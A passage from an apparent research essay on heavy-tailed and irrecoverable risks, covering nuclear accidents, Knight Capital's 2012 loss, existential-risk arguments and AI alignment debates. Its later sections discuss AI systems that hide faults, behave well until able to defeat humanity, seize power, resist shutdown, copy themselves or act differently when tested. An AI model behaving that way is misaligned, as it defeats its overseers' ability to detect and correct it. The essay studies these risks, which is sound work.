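Harm per reactor-year hardly changed according to the 2015 list, but more than doubled according to the 2016 list. Most of the difference comes from the new figure for Chernobyl, although the 2016 list also leaves out five costly accidents from the 1950s, some at sites that made weapons material. Neither list shows the large fall in harm that one might expect from the fall in accidents. Reforms that left a heavy tail in place would explain this just as well as reforms that made the tail fatter.

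### Causes from outside the plant

The reforms could have fattened the tail only if at least one of the three mechanisms connected them to the later disasters. Stored hazard fits poorly, because a reactor whose pumps stop failing does not become more dangerous the way a forest builds up fuel when nothing burns. The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi went into service during the 1970s, on a site already exposed to tsunamis. Chernobyl was a Soviet design, and most of the changes after Three Mile Island, such as new control-room simulators, were aimed at Western plants.

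Lost warnings are a more plausible explanation, since years without a serious accident can make operators and regulators overconfident. Tuned design is the explanation that best fits Fukushima. The plant had several backups for the failure of individual pumps and power supplies, and the tsunami disabled many of them at once. But the reforms would be responsible only if they drew effort away from flood protection, and the accident statistics contain no evidence that they did.

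*Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) attributed 95% of the risk from operating reactors to external factors, such as earthquakes and floods, based on a large database of precursors and the paper's own models of how incidents could develop into accidents. If this is right, operators who eliminated every failure that begins inside a plant would remove only about 5% of the risk. This supports Wentworth's view that correction can leave most of the harm in place, but it counts against the claim that correction made the harm worse, because repairs inside a plant do not make earthquakes or floods more severe.

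It also suggests that further effort would be more useful if aimed at external factors. Sornette and Ayoub calculated that new designs aimed at these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one in 300 years of operating the world's reactors. Wheatley and colleagues had estimated a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years, or an average of one every 87 to 216 years. If the two estimates are comparable, the new designs would make these accidents between 1.4 and 3.5 times rarer.

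## Failures that leave no chance to correct

After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, engineers elsewhere could study what had gone wrong and change their own plants. The earlier calculations about finding and fixing failures also assumed that someone survives each failure and fixes its cause. A failure is irrecoverable if nobody can apply its lessons afterwards, so people have to prevent it without first seeing it happen.

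### What correction requires

A failure can go uncorrected because nobody survives it with the means to act, nobody notices what happened or recognises it as a failure, or there isn't time to make a fix before the same cause does more harm.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. In November 1982 engineers sent it new software to protect the battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, so the engineers could not undo the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for about two decades, uses this example in *Irretrievability* (May 2026). Whether a failure is irrecoverable depends on who needs to learn from it. This one was irrecoverable for the lander, but NASA could check later probes for the same mistake.

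NASA lost contact with another probe, the Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. If so, the engineers had months to act but no sign that anything was wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island did have a sign, the reading on their gauge, but they took it to mean there was too much water.

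Sometimes people understand a problem but cannot fix it in time. In the comments on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth described what happened to the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. By his account, somebody accidentally connected a program that generated random test orders to the real stock market. Staff fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but by then the losses had ruined the firm. The error was in how the firm installed the software, so testing would not have caught it. Wentworth was an intern at another trading firm at the time, and said that everyone there already knew that one bug could ruin their firm.

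In the earlier model of finding and fixing, a failure that strikes once a century had a 90% chance of remaining after ten years, because engineers had a 10% chance of having seen and fixed it. If the failure is irrecoverable, no engineers are left in that 10% of cases. In the other 90%, the danger from this failure is as large as it was at the start, however many other failures engineers have fixed.

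### Trial and error on the scale of humanity

Other trading firms could learn from Knight Capital's failure. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considered catastrophes that would leave no outsiders to learn from them. He argued that people's attitudes and institutions for handling danger come from long experience of disasters such as epidemics, earthquakes, car accidents and world wars. Humanity as a whole survived all of these and adapted. With existential risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee new threats, act before any such disaster had happened, and accept the costs.

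Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, because some people worried at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere. Ignition was physically impossible, but the decision depended on what people knew then. They had to rely on theory, since a test that proved the theory wrong would have killed everyone.

Theoretical predictions about nuclear weapons can be badly wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, described in *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), American designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a disputed number of people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious levels of radiation. The designers survived and could look for their mistake, but a comparable mistake about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere would have left nobody alive to do so.

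The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky worried about the opposite error. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that people who demand proof of safety before every trial can never do anything new. The steam engine would have failed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and experience removes their faults, so a society that allows fewer trials leaves more errors uncorrected. Guarding against every conceivable harm also uses up resources that people would need to deal with an unexpected one.

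Wildavsky developed this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He generally preferred resilience (recovering from harm and learning from it) to anticipation (preventing harm in advance). According to Short's 1990 review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky favoured anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

Wildavsky's argument relied on a "rule of sacrifice", by which a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. When one company's design fails, for example, its competitors learn from it. The rule works only if the whole survives the failure of a part, which is untrue of an existential catastrophe. However, Wildavsky's letter did recommend guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and leaving the rest to resilience. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate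 the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can cope if one of them fails.

The two positions therefore conflict mainly over dangers that would be irrecoverable but are hard to predict. Wildavsky's rule favours resilience for anything hard to predict, while Bostrom's argument favours anticipation for anything irrecoverable. Neither strategy works well for such dangers, because nobody recovers from extinction and precautions against a poorly understood threat may target the wrong thing.

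They would also disagree about how much caution is worth. Suppose a new technology would save 10,000 lives a year but carried a single one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so if only people now alive count, the lives saved would exceed that within a year. Bostrom noted that counting future generations multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how much weight they get. With enough weight, the technology is not worth the risk. Wildavsky objected to such reasoning because a future that extends forever can outweigh any need of the people alive today.

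### The arithmetic of ruin

A small risk of irrecoverable failure becomes a large one if people take it often enough. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call such a failure "ruin", after the gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the game. If each period carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 periods is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Chance of ruin per period | Chance of surviving 100 periods | 1,000 periods | 10,000 periods |
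|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Taking a risk of ruin once may look reasonable, but the same reasoning would justify taking it again. Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps taking it will eventually be ruined. They add that waiting for evidence cannot help, because the evidence would arrive only with the ruin.

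This conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each period, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. If it falls more slowly, to 1/2% in the second period, 1/3% in the third and so on, ruin is still certain eventually, but the chance of surviving a million periods is about 87%. That chance would fall to 50% after around 10^30 periods.

Correcting ordinary failures produces the slower of these two declines when the rates of their causes are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. Nobody can achieve that decline for ruin by learning from past ruins, so the risk has to fall for some other reason, such as better theory or correcting precursors.

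Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it is permanent. This creates the same problem as the insurer's infinite expected loss, because a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin then looks as bad as a 1% chance.

They would apply their policy only to actions that might cause irreversible damage worldwide, and would require the people proposing such an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. For harm that stays local, they accept ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits. They thought genetically modified crops needed severe limits but that the harm from nuclear energy was comparatively limited. Many people would reverse that ranking, so anyone applying the principle must still judge which harms can spread.

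Similar arithmetic applies when many things must all work at once. Manheim points out in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a farm once needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, whereas a modern one may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If a farm needed 100 such services and each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one failed. Many farms rely on the same services, so those farms could all fail together.

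Manheim argues that civilisation could become fragile in this way even if every new technology were harmless by itself. People would then have no single dangerous invention to correct. Designers usually protect systems only against the faults they expect. But he says computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, so fragility does not have to increase.

### What survivors' records leave out

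People usually estimate the chance of a disaster from how often it has happened. This method is unreliable if the disaster tends to leave no one to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the problem with a giant volcanic eruption. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

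With those figures, about 500 of 1,000 planets like Earth would have the eruption, and 50 of those would still have inhabitants. The other 500 would have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. Of the 550 inhabited planets, only 50, or 9%, would have an eruption in their geological record. Inhabitants who took 9% as the probability of an eruption would underestimate the true value, 50%, by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its record, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in history-based probability estimates for events that would certainly end humanity.

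The effect is strongest for the largest disasters, so it hides the part of the tail that matters most. The list of epidemics since 429 BC, for example, could not have included one that killed everybody. The remedy is to look for evidence that would exist whether or not people had survived. Astronomers can search directly for asteroids 100 km wide, whereas nobody could find the crater of one that hit the Earth within the last million years, because nobody would be here to look.

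Anyone able to cite the Earth's survival as evidence lives on a planet that survived, whatever the odds were. This weakens an argument that Taleb and colleagues use to keep their precautionary principle from forbidding everything. They treat ordinary natural variation as practically free of ruin because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for 3 billion years and "otherwise we would not be here".

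Survival can still be some evidence of safety. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 planets above, there are another 1,000 that never have giant eruptions. All of the safe planets keep their inhabitants, but only 550 of the dangerous ones do. Someone who knows only that their planet is inhabited should raise their estimate of the chance that it is safe from 50% to about 65%. They would learn much more by studying the planet's volcanoes.

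A long safe record is even less informative about things that people do on purpose, because people who understand a subject can go straight to dangerous combinations that would arise in nature only more or less at random. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is almost unknown there because carbon dioxide normally puts it out. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release more oxygen, so somebody with a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants might be safe for billions of years, until they learned enough chemistry to start such a fire.

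Wildavsky inferred from rising safety that the benefits of new technologies outweigh their dangers. Short thought this went too far, partly because many supposedly new hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and partly because governments had helped by monitoring public health. Selection is a further reason for doubt, because a society that had been lucky with irrecoverable dangers would have the same record of rising safety as one that had never faced any. The record is good evidence that trial and error works for harms people survive.

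### The first critical try

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argued that if AI developers can make their systems safe by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong, humanity will probably survive. He concluded that researchers who want to improve the odds should concentrate on cases where that method fails, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a system that hides its faults.

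In his example of a problem that nobody notices, someone asks a future language model to design a simple, cheap fusion generator that they can build in their garage. The generator works as requested, so they share the plans online. They never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but it didn't mention the risk because the user only asked for a generator design. Once the plans have spread, anyone with them can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

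The generator passes every test its builder thinks of, so no failure appears until it is too late to recall the plans. In hindsight, asking about bombs is an obvious precaution. The example is worrying only if there are many such questions and people will overlook some of them, which would mean a heavy tail of different kinds of failure. In that case, a developer who added each missed question to a checklist after a disaster would still be unprepared for the next one.

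In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky accepted that developers can learn a lot from weak systems that cannot kill everyone, but argued that at some point they will run a system that can. He called this the first "critical" try, and argued that if they have made a serious enough mistake, they will not get another.

Several researchers thought this framing undervalued experiments. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), wrote that Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try with the much stronger claim that they can learn nothing beforehand. Christiano expected developers to learn a lot from trial and error. Sam Marks commented that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to find and fix the problem. Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical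 tries in AI alignment*, argued that developers can learn from failures that do not end humanity, and might even catch an AI system attempting to seize power.

In *Irretrievability*, published on 4 May 2026, Yudkowsky argued that experiments have to be survivable, so they always involve systems weaker than the one that matters. He denied ever having claimed that people must get everything right from theory alone. He compared the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars by watching how people handle ten dollars. A clever thief would return the ten dollars. Similarly, an AI system that reasons well would know when it was too weak to defeat humanity, and might behave well until that changed.

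He also used space probes as an example. NASA lost the Mars Observer even though it had sent earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. AI developers understand far less about what happens inside their systems, and he expects going from a safe test to a system that could kill everyone to be a much larger change than going from a vacuum chamber to space.

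Both sides therefore agree that weak systems can teach developers something, and disagree about whether it will be enough. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose ten separate flaws could each cause a catastrophe in the first system powerful enough, and each has an independent probability *f* of appearing in a weaker system in time for developers to fix it. The chance that they fix all ten is *f*^10:

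| Chance that each flaw appears early (*f*) | Chance that developers fix all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

How much correction can achieve depends partly on whether a single remaining flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe. If it is, a developer who finds 90% of the flaws will probably still fail. In the earlier example based on Texas City, a catastrophe needed three conditions together, and an *f* of 30% was enough to prevent about two-thirds of catastrophes.

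Having only one try does not by itself mean that failure is likely. Yudkowsky used France's defeat in 1940 as an example. France had begun building the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications, in 1929, but the Germans came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders thought possible. France had no chance to rebuild its defences and try again. But Germany had also staked a great deal on the attack, and it won. An AI system that tried to seize power might also get only one attempt, and people could learn from it if it failed.

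Not every badly aligned system would seek power, either. One that merely cheated to get a high score could do a lot of harm and still leave people able to correct it. Having only one try matters most if a system with the wrong aims is likely to seek control and able to take it.

Developers might also hope to build a system that helps them correct its own aims. In the comments on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth warned that if the system's ability to help is ever inadequate, developers will be unable to repair it later and will have to start again with a new AI. This resembles Viking 1, where the fault was in the equipment that received the repairs. Developers could start again only if the first system had not prevented it.

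### Whether a capable system would handle rare cases

Shah's argument that rare mistakes by AI systems are very unlikely to end humanity has three premises:

1. It is very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by mistake or by random exploration, so the danger comes from a system that is trying to cause one.
2. Such a system must generalise very well, because it has no earlier existential catastrophe to learn from.
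3. A system that generalises well will also handle rare cases well, or at least learn from them as they arise.

Therefore, a long tail of rare mistakes is not what makes AI an existential risk.

The fusion generator story challenges the first premise. The model is not trying to hurt anyone, and the catastrophe comes from people who use its work. Shah could reply that those people are trying to cause harm. That may be true, but the plans reached them because of a rare oversight, the kind of failure he meant his argument to exclude.

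The second premise is more secure, since nobody can practise ending humanity. But a system that was exceptionally good at designing viruses could be very dangerous without being good at much else, and there would then be less reason to expect it to handle unfamiliar situations well.

Most of the discussion concerned the third premise. Shah himself raised the main objection, that a system's abilities might generalise while its aims did not. He thought this plausible but was not persuaded that aims have their own long tail. People can often explain a task to another person, who then does it with few mistakes or at least knows when the risk of error is too high. Shah attributed this to general reasoning and knowledge of the world, which a highly capable AI system would presumably also have.

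Wentworth replied that even the best possible prediction would not determine what a system should aim for. If its instructions or training data point at the wrong target, better prediction only helps it reach that target. Suppose developers train a system to produce answers that human raters approve of. A system that predicted the raters perfectly would also predict when they would approve of a convincing falsehood. The true answer and the approved answer are usually the same, so the problem would appear mainly in the rare cases where the raters are wrong.

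The example shows how a system's abilities and aims can diverge, but not how often they will. Wentworth thought there was a strong chance that good prediction would be enough in practice, and put the chance that advanced AI would be aligned by default at 20% or more. He worried that nobody had a model that could predict when good prediction would stop being enough. If that happened at some unknown level of ability, a long run of well-behaved systems would give little warning.

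Shah also raised the possibility that a mostly aligned system might become more aligned over time, though he was unsure how this fit with Wentworth's picture. Wentworth suggested instructing the system to treat its instructions as evidence of what people want rather than take them literally. If that worked, the system would correct many details that developers got wrong, but they would still have to get that one instruction right.

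If Shah's premises are all true, the remaining danger is a capable system with the wrong aims, and ordinary blunders give little warning of it. A developer could fix thousands of blunders without learning whether a system's aims were right, so the premises do not show that correction can deal with this danger. Marks's suggestion is more relevant, because clumsy attempts at deception would be evidence about aims.

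### Learning from weaker systems

OpenAI has based its approach partly on the hope of avoiding a single critical try. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), it argued for releasing less powerful systems and learning from their use, in order to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It said gradual releases would also give the public and governments time to adapt. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had at first withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected a sudden leap to human-level AI. It now expected a series of steadily more capable systems, each of which could provide lessons for the next.

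This is close to Wildavsky's case for resilience, and it works as long as each system's failures are survivable. Smaller steps make each new system more like the last, so more of the lessons should carry over. But they also mean taking more steps. If ten large steps each carry a 5% risk of ruin, the chance of surviving all ten is about 60%. Replacing them with 100 small steps at 0.5% each leaves that chance almost unchanged. If each small step instead carries a 0.1% risk, the chance rises to about 90%. Dividing a step into ten reduces the total risk only if each new step carries less than about a tenth of the original step's risk.

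Developers can probably still learn by fixing failures as they arise, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe that left nobody able to respond. But if that is mainly because the systems have been too weak to cause one, rather than because of safeguards or training, this record becomes less reassuring as the systems grow more capable.

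## Conditions under which tail risk can be managed

Wentworth's conclusion depends on all three of his premises, so people can manage a heavy tail by making at least one of them false for a given system. Engineers, insurers and regulators have several ways of doing this, all of which have drawbacks and can fail.

### Capping the harm from one event

A cap limits the damage whatever started it, so it also protects against causes nobody has thought of. It reduces expected loss most when the tail is heaviest. Lowering the fire insurer's cap from $10 billion to $100 million a month would cut its expected loss by about 90% if α is 0.5, but by 6% if α is 1.5. Compartments, limits on how much is at stake and automatic shut-off can act as caps, provided they work without anyone first noticing the problem.

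The trading firm Knight Capital had a limit but no automatic shut-off. Wentworth blamed its 2012 loss on misdirected test orders, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives a different cause.

Knight once used a program called Power Peg, which filled a customer's large order by sending many small orders to the market. It counted the shares as it went and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step to another part of the system and did not retest the program. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers.

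On 1 August the eighth server ran the old program, which no longer stopped when it should have. In response to 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

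The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but trading continued after the limit was reached. Staff had to watch a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted within about a second. If the loss had been proportional to the positions, it would have been roughly $140,000.

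Automatic stops sometimes halt a system that is working properly. Knight handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares, and the account also held positions from ordinary business, so a false alarm could have been expensive, though it would still have cost far less than the accident.

Compartments can also fail if the same fault gets into all of them. Only one of Knight's servers was faulty at first, but staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven, which made those run the old program too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on such safeguards.

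### Growing no faster than correction

Gradual expansion is normally a good precaution, but it helps only if the early stages expose the system to the conditions it will operate under later. Knight had installed the new software on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. This revealed nothing, because the orders that set off the old program began to arrive only on 1 August, when the New York Stock Exchange started a new trading scheme.

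Managing tail risk also requires enough time for repairs. Suppose each machine in a fleet develops a certain fault once every 1,000 days on average, and engineers need 30 days to fix it after they first see it. A fleet of 100 machines will have about three more failures in that time, and a fleet of 1,000 will have about 30. To keep the number at about three in the larger fleet, the engineers would have to fix the fault in three days.

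A heavy tail makes the problem much worse. Suppose a company has run 1,000 machines for ten years and suddenly expands to 10,000. As in the earlier model, the causes of failure have evenly spread rates, and the rarer ones do more harm. Failures per year and expected harm per year both immediately rise tenfold. Both then start to fall because the larger fleet gains experience faster.

| | Time to return to the level before the expansion |
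|---|---|
| Number of failures per year | 9 years |
| Expected harm per year, α = 3 | 31 years |
| Expected harm per year, α = 2 | 99 years |
| Expected harm per year, α = 1.5 | about 1,000 years |
| Expected harm per year, α = 1.1 | about 100 billion years |

The same model limits how fast a fleet can grow without increasing its total remaining harm. If the fleet's size grows in proportion to *t*^(α−1), where *t* is the time since the first machine went into use, total experience grows in proportion to *t*^α. The remaining harm per machine then falls in proportion to *t*^−(α−1), which exactly offsets the fleet's growth. Under this limit, a company with 1,000 machines in year 10 could have 2,000 by year 20 if α is 2, by year 40 if α is 1.5, and by about year 10,000 if α is 1.1.

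The number of failures is a poor guide to this limit. In the model, if a fleet grows by the same percentage every year, failures per year level off while the expected harm keeps rising, so managers who watched only the number of failures would think they were keeping up with the risk.

Slow growth can also lead to more deaths if the new technology would replace something more dangerous. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so holding back its fleet could cause more injuries than it prevents. One company's restraint also achieves little if its competitors expand instead.

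### Fixing classes of failure

Knight had a warning ten months before its large loss. In October 2011 staff used test data in a weekend exercise, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using it when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Wentworth's account of test orders in the real market may be partly based on this earlier accident.

Knight responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop offering prices after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a list. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its controls could stop mistaken orders regardless of which system sent them or why. The second failure came from a different fault in a different system and cost about 60 times as much. Premise 3 seems true of this case if the cause is the particular fault, but false if the cause is the lack of a general check on outgoing orders.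 How many failures a fix prevents depends partly on how broadly engineers define the cause.

Operators lost control of the chain reaction at EBR-I, a small experimental reactor that began operating in Idaho in 1951. Wheatley and colleagues cite a presentation by Jukka Laaksonen, a nuclear industry executive, according to which the accident led to a mandatory design principle that a reactor producing power must have a "negative power coefficient". In such a reactor, a rise in power itself slows the chain reaction.

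Suppose something raises a reactor's power by 1%. If feedback increases the excess by 10% every second, the power will more than double within 50 seconds, but if feedback reduces the excess by 10% every second, the excess will have almost disappeared by then. The engineers do not need to know whether the initial rise came from a faulty pump, an operator's mistake or something they have never considered.

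The principle protects only reactors that follow it, and only against one class of accident. At low power, Chernobyl's reactor had a positive power coefficient, so a rise in power could cause a further rise. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the cores melted after the chain reaction had stopped, because radioactive decay continues to produce heat after shutdown. Laaksonen's presentation also described newer designs that would remove this heat for long periods without mains or generator power.

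Proofs can also cover cases that nobody has seen. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, but a proof can cover every one. For example, a trading program might be required never to send orders for more shares than the customer requested. This rule holds at the start, when the program has sent no orders. If each step orders no more than the number of shares still needed, the rule also holds after every step, regardless of how many steps there are or how many shares the customer requested.

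A proof applies only to the written rule and the software examined. A proof about Knight's new software would not have prevented the loss, because the eighth server was running the old software. A separate check comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it could have stopped the trading on any server. Wentworth, who did not insist on proofs either, proposed in the comments on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that AI safety should meet the standard engineers would apply to a completely new bridge design.

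Fixing a whole class of failures at once helps most when there are many kinds of failure. Koopman's hypothetical car, which faced 100,000 kinds of surprise, was barely safer after a billion miles of testing. If those kinds fell into 100 equal classes, and engineers could fix a whole class after seeing one example, the same billion miles would remove almost all of the danger. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* recommends using road data to identify classes of unusual situation that might exist. However, it is hard to know where a class ends. A fix that is too narrow repeats Knight's mistake, and one that is too broad can stop a system from doing useful things.

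### Falling back when the situation is unfamiliar

A car that cannot handle a situation may still be able to detect that the situation is unfamiliar, and then slow down or stop. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* treats this ability as necessary because engineers cannot anticipate every surprise. If Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise could always stop safely, a detector that caught nine out of ten surprises would immediately do as much good as finding and fixing surprises over 230 billion miles of driving.

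The detector's main drawback is false alarms. Koopman's car meets one surprise per million miles. If the detector also raised a false alarm every 1,000 miles, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every surprise. Engineers could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more surprises.

People tend to ignore alarms that rarely matter. On the morning of Knight's accident, its computers sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled", starting at about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

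A detector is also of little use without a safe state to fall back on. Knight could have reached one by disconnecting from the market, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. Other systems are dangerous to stop. An airliner has to keep flying until it can land, and a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down. A driverless car can request help from a remote assistant, but the assistant may give the wrong answer.

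The hardest cases are unfamiliar situations that the system mistakes for familiar ones. In Koopman's stop-sign example, a car's software might classify the construction worker as an ordinary pedestrian, and the detector would then not raise an alarm.

### Estimating the tail in advance

To decide how low a cap should be or how fast to expand, people need some idea of how likely results larger than any on record are. Statisticians can estimate this with extreme-value theory, which deals with the largest results in a sample. For a wide range of processes, the amounts by which results exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves that includes power laws. Statisticians can therefore fit such a curve to the largest results they have and extend it to larger ones.

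Chen and Wang describe a standard way of estimating α, the Hill estimator. If *X*₁ is the largest loss on record, *X*₂ the second largest and so on, the estimate from the *k* largest losses is

α ≈ *k* / [ln(*X*₁/*X*ₖ) + ln(*X*₂/*X*ₖ) + … + ln(*X*ₖ/*X*ₖ)].

Suppose the five largest fires cost $100 million, $50 million, $30 million, $25 million and $20 million. The formula gives an α of about 1.6, but a common variant that uses *k* − 1 in place of *k* gives about 1.3. With so few fires, even a minor technical choice changes the estimate a lot.

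Analysts usually calculate the estimate for many values of *k* and look for a range in which it stays steady. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, it is steady at about 0.85 when they use roughly the largest 5% of fires. Some data have no steady range, which suggests that the method may be misleading. Chen and Wang also warn that one popular check on the fit, which uses the average amount by which losses exceed a threshold, does not work when the mean is infinite.

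Developers of language models have a similar problem, because they may test a model on 1,000 requests before it answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies extreme-value theory to this problem. The method relies on variation in a model's answers to the same request. A model may refuse a harmful request almost every time but comply once in a million attempts. A single attempt will probably show only a refusal, but the probability of compliance shows how close the request came to succeeding.

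The researchers estimated this probability for each test request. They then considered *Q*(*n*), the probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds, and assumed that for large *n*

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*b*).

They found the constants *C* and *b* from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The power of ten in these odds has fallen by a third, from six to four, and the formula predicts that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

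Jones and colleagues tested the method on four versions of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They compared it with a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests instead of concentrating on the riskiest. They reported average errors as powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

| What they forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell-curve method |
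|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest request | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 tests) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

Forecasts for the riskiest request used 100 to 1,000 tests to predict the result for 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error in the table covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even the large errors were small in absolute terms. Underestimating the risk can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The extreme-value method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

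The researchers also gave a model multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the background instructions and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 points and 18 points respectively. Multiple-choice answers may not reliably predict what a model does when it can act freely.

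These forecasts can help developers fix a failure before it happens, which, according to premise 2, they cannot do by waiting. But developers must first know which behaviour to look for, because the method can only estimate how often a known kind of failure will occur, not reveal kinds nobody has thought to test.

The forecasts also depend on later requests resembling the test requests. People who want harmful answers will change their requests until something works, and a model that detected a test might behave differently in use. Another problem is how far the forecasts must extend beyond the tests. Jones and colleagues forecast results for at most about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Forecasting from 1,000 tests to a billion requests would extend the curve by a factor of a million.

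Extrapolation fails if the process changes beyond the range of the data. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a simple mathematical model in which a system causes no loss until some quantity, such as the computing power used to train it, passes a critical level. Losses can then jump and follow a heavy tail. Every measurement below the critical level would be zero, so extrapolating from those measurements would give zero losses above it too. The model does not establish that real AI systems have such a threshold, but if they do, past losses will not reveal it.

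### Keeping the ability to recover

If people cannot predict a catastrophe, they may still be able to survive it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or permanently preventing recovery. The probability of extinction from a given danger is

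*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If these are 10%, 20% and 5% per century, the risk of extinction is 0.1% per century.

Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one people can halve most cheaply. In this example, taking five percentage points off *c* would halve the risk, but taking five off *g* would reduce it by only a quarter. Some layers are hardly worth strengthening. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, for example, so it is better to spend money on deflecting asteroids and storing food. In most other cases, the cheap improvements to one layer soon run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three.

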